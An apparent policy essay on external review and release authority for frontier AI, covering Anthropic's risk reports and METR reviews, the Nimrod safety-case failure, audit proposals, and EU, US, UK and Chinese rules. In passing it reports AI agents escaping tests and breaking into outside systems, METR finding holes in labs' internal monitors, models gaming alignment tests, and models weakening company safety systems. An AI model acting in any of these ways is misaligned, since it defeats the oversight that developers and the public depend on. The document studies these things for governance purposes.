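The schedule for outside review is weaker. Anthropic's chief executive and the responsible officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, so they begin after the executives have decided, unless someone has sought their comments earlier. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's and may require this later.

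The reports also come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the rules on external review do not cover that analysis. The rules also do not require the company to answer a reviewer in writing. Anthropic's executives could in principle release a model before the reviewer had begun the review.

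### What can the Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The review can cover the whole report or only some sections, and it can be public or private. Anthropic also committed to brief the trustees regularly.

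These powers fill part of the gap in the mandatory rule, because the trustees can request a review even when Anthropic thinks a model is below the threshold. They also keep management from choosing a reviewer alone. But these reviews happen only if the trustees request them, and the public may never learn the findings of a private one.

The Trust did not request an outside audit for the August 2026 risk report. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it had not used its power to do so and recommends that it use it next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports that the Trust had not asked for an audit. Both accounts probably rely on the risk report itself, so they do not confirm each other, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate its trustees' interest in an audit.

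In October and November, METR, an outside organization, reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research under arrangements with Anthropic. It did not review the section on biological and chemical weapons. That section also deserved outside review, because Anthropic had recently changed its threshold there from AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

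The change may be justified, since almost any useful biology tool helps somebody. But a reviewer who checks only whether a model has crossed the current threshold would miss that the developer changed it.

Anthropic included a review of the misalignment section by its own model, Claude, which has excellent access but no independence from the company. thezvi reports that Claude raised the sensible worry that a company may end up training models to look good on the measurements it plans to take.

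### What do OpenAI and Google promise?

OpenAI's and Google's policies leave more to the companies' discretion. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to having outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. It makes a similar conditional commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by trying to get around them. An internal group reviews the evidence, may ask for independent expert opinions, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which then decides.

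Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies decide whether a safety case is adequate before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. Google used outside testers on Gemini 3 Pro, but the framework does not require an outside review of the safety case before release.

On paper, then, Anthropic's commitments are the most detailed of the three. In practice the difference is smaller than the documents suggest. OpenAI let METR examine its agents after the Hugging Face break-in and later let it attack the internal monitoring system, neither of which its framework required. Anthropic's broadest access for METR was voluntary too. The companies have generally done more than their rules demand, which is welcome, but it also means that they could do less without breaking any rule of their own. (Some laws now deal with outside evaluation as well, and they are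 harder to drop.)

### How did the Nimrod's independent adviser fail?

A reviewer can have a separate name, a separate budget and full access and still not review anything. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

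In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer whom the government appointed to investigate, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refueling and ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct and the refueling equipment had been dangerous for years. Two of the relevant design changes dated from 1979 and 1989, so the people who prepared the safety case had plenty of time to notice them.

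BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, drew up most of the safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team commissioned it and managed the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ could have caught this by reading BAE's reports, but according to Haddon-Cave, who called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant," it supported the work without reading any of them. It also sent an inadequately briefed representative to the meeting at which the customer accepted the safety case, and never made its own role clear.

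QinetiQ passes the usual test of independence because it had not written the safety case and did not work for BAE Systems. But it worked for the project team, which wanted the safety case finished, so it had little reason to raise problems. Sandia was in much the same position with the Atomic Energy Commission but still reported the weak fuel capsule it had found, so working for an organization with a stake in the outcome does not guarantee a bad review.

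Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. AI developers and reviewers face a similar temptation to assume a model is safe when it has been in public use for a few weeks without a disaster, as Claude Opus 4.6 had been when METR reviewed it. A few weeks of use is much weaker evidence of safety than the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, which turned out not to be enough.

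The Nimrod case also suggests a simple safeguard: requiring reviewers to disclose what they did. A list of the documents QinetiQ had read would have shown how little it had read. METR's better reviews describe the material it received, the questions it asked and the answers it could not verify, so readers can tell a light review from a thorough one.

### Would audits work better?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version of that disclosure. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would get deep, secure access to private information. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, so readers would know how much confidence it supports.

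The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Under the proposal, the first level is a starting point for frontier AI generally, and the second level is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

METR's work ranges from a light reading of one document to a long study inside the company, and a newspaper could describe either as "METR's independent review." Finding out which kind of review took place currently takes some digging, but grading reviews by level would make it obvious.

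The higher levels would be expensive, because an auditor who assumes the company may lie needs records the company cannot alter, people who can interpret them and secure places to work. Some of the technology does not exist yet. Unless somebody supervises the auditors, companies may also shop for the cheapest one who can award the level they want. A high grade for an audit that addressed the wrong question would make matters worse, as it would have for the Nimrod.

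In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues propose a more modest review, in which an outside party checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expect this to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They warn that reviews cost money and could lead to leaks or damage the company's reputation, but think companies can partly reduce these problems by borrowing practices from other industries. They offer versions ranging from minimal to comprehensive, so a company could start small.

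Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review of this kind about once a year. The review will cover the policy's main procedures, but not whether the company's conclusions about risk are correct.

Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 suggests what such a check might find. Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating its policy, and failed to build one set of tests around the safety margin the policy called for. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. The company judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

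The three-day delay is trivial. The missing techniques matter more, because leaving them out can make a model look weaker than it is. An outside reviewer might have agreed that the risk was minimal, but a second opinion on that judgment would have been useful.

A more basic weakness of compliance reviews is that the company writes the rules. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. A reviewer could find perfect compliance with each version and still miss a steady loosening of the rules. Comparing the versions would help, and Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a log of changes.

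The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees outside assessment mainly as an addition to a developer's own work. It says outsiders can confirm a company's results, test how well they hold up or supply expertise that the company lacks. All three are useful, and a company can arrange them without new institutions, but the company decides when it needs help and what to do with the results. The Forum's members are also the organizations under assessment, and its version of outside assessment predictably requires the least of them.

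### Do outsiders know enough?

Developers can fairly claim to know their models best. They trained the models, have the records, and employ many of the people who understand the technology. Harold Finger made much the same argument about space reactors in 1963.

AI reviews so far do not support a strong version of this objection. METR says it found novel vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, in about three weeks each time. The companies' own engineers had built those systems and had far longer to examine them. Finding many of the other problems, such as a badly designed staff survey, required care more than rare technical knowledge.

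Reviewers often cannot tell whether a developer's internal number is plausible without help from someone who has worked with similar numbers. Even after 11 weeks, METR and Anthropic researchers were both quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on research speed. Reviewers can hire people from the developers to fill this gap, but those people still have friends there, habits of thought they learned there and sometimes shares in the company. The nuclear launch program never fully solved this problem either, since its reviewers came largely from the agencies and laboratories that built the power sources.

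There is a trade-off between knowing AI developers well and being independent of them, and one organization probably cannot have the most of both. It would make sense to combine a team like METR's, which knows the companies well, with reviewers from aviation or nuclear safety, who know little about language models but have seen many bad safety cases.

### Could reviewers leak secrets or go soft?

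Each outside reviewer is another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in one year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, someone systematically probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

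METR also limits what its own staff know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which covers unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved learn which developer they are working with, and they refer to the project by a codename.

A leak from METR could do serious harm, especially if it helped someone steal a model or copy a dangerous technique. Reviewers can work with the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic now does. This makes a leak less likely but gives the developer more control, since it owns the building and the laptops. That tradeoff is reasonable for technical secrets, as long as reviewers can share their conclusions outside the company.

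The risk that reviewers become too lenient is harder to manage. A reviewer who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back, and METR's influence depends heavily on invitations. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

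METR's behavior so far is somewhat reassuring. It published its harshest criticism of Anthropic in May 2026 and had more access by the fall than before, which suggests that Anthropic did not punish it for the criticism.

But METR has so far agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its criticism has done little more than embarrass Anthropic. The arrangement has not been tested by a case in which METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic, with a competitor close behind, disagrees. The reviewer would then need access that the company could not withdraw during the dispute. A fixed contract of a year or more, with any early termination made public, would provide some of that protection and would be little burden to a developer that did not intend to end the contract early.

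## Who can stop an AI release?

As of December 2026, no official in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it. China comes closest to a launch authority for AI, because its internet regulator vets chatbots, mainly for forbidden content, before the public can use them. Elsewhere the developer decides, and governments can step in only afterward, if at all.

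| Jurisdiction | Must an official approve a release? | Must the developer use outsiders? | What can officials do afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | Yes, to test the model, in most cases, if the developer follows the code of practice | Ask for a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, and impose fines |
| United States (federal) | No | No, but developers can volunteer for government tests | Apply general laws; the 2026 executive order adds no power to block a model |
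| California | No | No, but large developers must disclose how far they used outsiders | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | No | No | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| United Kingdom | No | No, but developers can volunteer for government tests | Apply general laws; the AI Security Institute has no veto |
| China | In practice, yes, for services open to the public | No, a company may assess itself | Order changes or suspend the service |

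### What must a developer do before a release in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

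The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with these models. Before a release, the developer lists the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, which must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, in words or numbers, and compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

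That last rule works like a veto held by the developer. The developer sends a report with its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which makes it very close to a safety case. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, or even receive it before the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides a shorter version with its reasons.

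The code requires independent outside evaluators, which no American or British rule does. The evaluators must know the risk they are assessing, and the developer must give them enough access, information and time. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. METR had half that time with Claude Mythos 5.1, though it may not have been working under the code.

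A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The field has so few reviewers that the second exception could apply often.

The evaluators test the model, but no outsider has to review the company's written argument before release, so a doubtful premise like the one in Google DeepMind's scheming case could get through even if every test was sound. The developer also chooses the evaluators, but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

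### What can the Commission do after a release?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power closest to refusing a release. The Commission may "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a developer that does not comply risks a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers safeguards in those talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could produce better safeguards than a fine would, but the public may be using the model during the talks.

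A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission about a model by simple majority, so the Commission does not have to rely on its own staff or wait for an accident. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures. A regulation in force since August 10 covers how developers must give access for an evaluation and how the Commission appoints outside experts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These experts would examine a model for the government, not the developer, which puts them closer to the launch board's position than METR is.

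Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter had supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical staff more and hire them faster, as the British institute does.

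Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is less confident. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Pandit says a developer can respond to a restriction by announcing that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer deals with the problem.

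### Are models exempt while developers test them?

The Commission's first major case may depend on whether these powers apply to a model before its release. In October it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

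Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a plausible defense. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because both happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation," built around the moment a product enters the market, and sees no consensus on how it applies before then.

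However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test. On one reading, the test stops being exempt once the model reaches a real company's systems. On another, real-world testing means a test that the developer planned to run in real-world conditions, so an escape is an accident during exempt research.

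The Commission argues that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. People familiar with the planned investigations also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The investigations would then focus on what the companies should have foreseen rather than what the models did. This reading fits the code, under which signatories assess risk throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act leaves out.

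Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argues more narrowly that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model internally. On that view, the EU could act on agents that companies use for their own engineering, where METR found serious weaknesses in oversight. The argument would not help much with the summer's incidents, which happened in tests rather than ordinary internal use.

If the companies' defense succeeds, the AI Office will have the least power over a model before its release, when stopping it would do the most good. The office could still enforce other duties, such as the code's requirement that developers report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

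### What did the White House set up in 2026?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for the government to examine some models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits American leadership in AI partly to the refusal to burden the industry with regulation. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order says it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models.

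The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners," organizations that get it early. Officials can use the time to study the model and protect their own systems, but they cannot block the launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

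An earlier draft of the order was stricter and proposed a 90-day window. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness.

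Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless treats the new institutions as important, and describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. A voluntary program can become hard to refuse, especially for a company that wants government contracts. But the order's test covers only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify.

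The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money. Sandia is the same type of center, so this would be close to the arrangement for SNAP-10A and would share its main weakness, which is that the centers depend on the agencies that hire them.

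Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the process works. The administration finalized its framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, but fewer to hide the rules for using them.

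OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing body, access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI can tell a developer about a problem and suggest a fix, but it cannot hold up the release.

### What do California and New York require?

American states have gone further than the federal government, but only on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk and disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, though they can comply by reporting that they involved none.

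SB 53 also applies to internal deployment, which many rules don't cover. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines, but the law gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

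In June 2025, New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk first, but a court could have disagreed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to remove the prohibition and bring the bill close to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

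Federal rules may override both laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would create a national framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with a voluntary system, developers could have fewer legal duties and still no federal reviewer.

### What powers do Britain and China have?

The UK AI Security Institute probably has more technical skill than any other government tester, but it has no legal power over releases. The British government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, which might have strengthened the institute's access. For now, a developer can ignore the institute's findings or stop cooperating.

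Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The process is officially a filing, but in practice it works much like a license, because regulators test the model and can ask for changes, and the company waits for them to finish before it launches.

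However, most of the 31 risks listed in the technical standard for the assessment concern content, such as subversion, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model that could help with a cyberattack or escape from a test could still pass. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outsider. The rules also do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they exclude most internal deployment.

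China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). China already has an authority that can hold up a launch, so it could add checks for catastrophic risks to its existing process more easily than a Western government could build a new one. It is unclear whether it would use independent reviewers.

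### Who inside a company can say no?

Most governments do not decide whether an AI model is released, so the launch authority usually works for the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive or the officer responsible for the safety policy could presumably hold back a model by refusing to approve the risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could respond to a reckless decision by helping to change the board, but probably too slowly to stop a particular release.

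OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model, but the company's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote this power into agreements with OpenAI when it restructured in October 2025, so the power would be harder to abolish than an ordinary company policy. However, the committee's members are OpenAI directors and depend largely on the company's staff for information.

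Google's corporate governance bodies may work well internally, but an outsider would have trouble finding out which person had accepted a particular risk.

The European code encourages companies to separate these jobs. A signatory can comply by assigning risk oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. That executive has less reason to play down a problem. But the heads of research or products would still manage the risks from their own work, and all of them would answer to the same board.

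An insider can act faster than a regulator and knows more about the model. But the insider also suffers from saying no, because a delay can lose customers and disappoint investors. OpenAI's pauses and delay in August show that a company will sometimes accept those risks, although OpenAI had just had a very public accident.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

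Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The February policy kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

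This argument is right that a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others. But it also makes the original promise look strange, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made that promise. A promise to stop is mainly useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it came to have more to lose.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that giving up firm thresholds could let danger build gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Harsher critics signed a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the dropped commitment.

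Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a collective slowdown. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that a pause was needed for safety research to catch up. Soares reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. His call is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its own promise, but it leaves open who would enforce a joint one. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to bring the leading developers together to discuss pacing the technology. A Commission spokesperson insisted that the EU already had everything it needed to enforce safeguards.

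### Should governments license AI releases?

A licensing requirement would make every developer wait for permission. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a similar plan that year, with an independent oversight body.

Supporters of licensing have a good argument about the burden of proof. When a regulator can only act after release, a shortage of staff favors the developer, because the model stays on sale until someone builds a case against it. Under licensing, the developer would have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. Licensing also works for models with downloadable weights, since no authority can recall the weights once people have copied them. It would also have answered Kaplan's objection to pausing alone, at least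 for companies in the same country.

Altman later changed his position, telling the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. When Trump postponed the 2026 order, he similarly said that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, as quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). A company or president with an interest in moving fast would likely take this view, but that doesn't make it wrong. A 90-day wait is a long time when developers release new models every few months.

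Foreign competition is a weaker objection to licensing AI releases than it sounds. China, the rival American officials worry about most, already requires developers to get clearance for public services. Those developers have kept releasing strong models, so waiting for approval need not cripple an industry. But China mostly reviews content. A serious review of catastrophic risk would probably take longer, and a developer could still move some of its work to a country that doesn't require a license.

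People who otherwise have little in common with the White House share its worry about regulatory capture. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Small companies and universities often can't afford the lawyers and months of testing that large developers can. A high threshold would spare most small developers, but the largest companies would still have the most influence over where it is set and which tests count.

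The most serious problem is that nobody has a good standard for granting or refusing a license. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), questioned whether regulators had the technical means to make licensing work. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He said that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

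Better tests would help, but regulators also need to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European code leaves this to each developer, and the American threshold is classified and covers only hacking. A licensing agency that took over today would have to choose a limit with little evidence, so it could needlessly block useful models or give dangerous ones official approval. American officials approved nuclear launches for decades without numerical safety guidelines, so an AI agency could start without them too. But developers would then not know what they had to prove, and outsiders could not tell when the agency had given in to pressure.

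## Where does the comparison with a nuclear launch fail?

An agency that licensed AI releases would have much the same job as the authority that approves launches of nuclear payloads, which is to decide whether a project may go ahead. But AI differs from a launch in at least six ways that make this job harder. Most of these differences can be partly fixed, and one of them partly favors AI.

Critics attacked nuclear comparisons well before anyone proposed a launch-style review. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the idea of using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI, which the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both supported. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated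 Like Nuclear Energy*, objected that the argument for a risk of human extinction depended on the "hypothetical and unproven" premise that current language models might soon lead to artificial general intelligence.

Much of the criticism of nuclear analogies for AI is about bombs, treaties and international inspectors. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Only one of the review's four groups of works, a fairly new one, deals with safety regulation within a country. Critics in this literature point out that AI has countless uses, that private companies build it, that it advances quickly and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that these differences can be useful because they can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

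That reply is fair, but a comparison can supply vocabulary and warnings and still be a poor reason to copy an institution. Launch review does have one advantage over the bomb as a comparison. It requires no claim about extinction, only a system that could do serious harm and a builder with reasons to underrate the danger.

### A launch happens once

A rocket leaves the pad once, and officials can refuse the launch until then, but the risk continues after liftoff. According to Shockley, modern safety analyses usually divide a mission into six phases, from prelaunch to the long term. The SNAP-10A safeguards report used three: launch to orbit, orbit to start-up, and start-up to re-entry. Ground controllers had to send the start-up command hours after liftoff, so they could still have left the reactor off after the launch.

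An AI model can do harm much earlier in its life than a nuclear payload can, because a company's staff use it before the public does. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) recounts how agents have already broken into outside systems during tests. Barrett and colleagues describe a slower danger. A model used inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems, on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could exploit the weakness. Examining the later model alone would not reveal this. After release, the developer keeps changing the model and users find new ways around its safeguards.

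A decision to block an AI system's release can come too late, and an approval can go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when an important assumption fails.

METR took another approach in its study of AI agents inside four companies, assessing each company's use of AI over a fixed period. It designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. This could catch a dangerous model that a company never sells, though perhaps months after staff began using it, so it works better as a supplement to pre-release review than as a replacement.

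Once the launch review group has issued its safety evaluation report, its chair can handle last-minute issues on the group's behalf. If the chair of an AI review group had the same authority, they could clear a minor update in a day and call the other reviewers back for a major one.

### Nobody can calculate what a model will do

Launch analysts can start from physics. Shockley describes a three-step method that analysts set out before the Mars Science Laboratory mission. They first simulate how the generator would respond to particular accidents, then run many random accident sequences to estimate how much fuel might escape, and finally model where the fuel would go and whom it would harm. The mission's safety analysis estimated 0.000962 expected health effects, or about one per 1,000 such launches. A reviewer who doubts that number can find the step that produced it and change an assumption.

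AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting, from a model's training, how it will behave in an untested situation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra worries that people are planning to verify and audit safety claims when companies do not yet make claims precise enough to check.

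A nuclear reviewer can redo the calculations for an accident that has never happened, while an AI reviewer mostly has to sample a model's behavior and argue about how far the sample generalizes.

Launch analysts also work with incomplete knowledge. The heating on Sandia's re-entry test did not fit the standard theory, and the dispute over the shuttle's boosters was about whether to trust the record of old rockets or the judgment of engineers. Some launch analysts report separately how much of their uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. AI developers could do the same without waiting for a theory. Most of their uncertainty would probably come from ignorance, and seeing that in writing would help the person deciding on a release.

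A gate also needs a rule for cases where nobody knows whether a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues propose that a sufficiently advanced system be deployed only once someone can write an adequate safety case for it. This rule would let a gate work without a theory of the risk, but it would also block some safe models. Cotra proposes a slower remedy, in which companies publish their evidence about risk so that outsiders can develop standards instead of relying on private judgment.

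### AI has no unit of harm

Launch analysts use radiation dose as a common measure. They can multiply the dose by the number of people who receive it and convert the total into an estimated number of illnesses. The same unit works for a generator and a reactor, so NSPM-20 can apply one set of dose guidelines to both.

Radiation dose is a less certain measure of harm than it seems. Regulators commonly assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no completely safe level, but others dispute this for small doses. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report on how the race to build AI is undermining nuclear regulation, responds to critics of the assumption. Regulators set dose limits long ago without settling this dispute, so AI regulators may not need a perfect measure either.

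Reviewers of AI releases would need a way to measure harm and a model's ability to cause it, but AI lacks both measures. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own definition of severe harm before they could review DeepMind's safety case. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where every step is the same size. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in real ability, or hardly any. Reviewers could use benchmark scores to rank models, but not to conclude that one is twice as dangerous as another.

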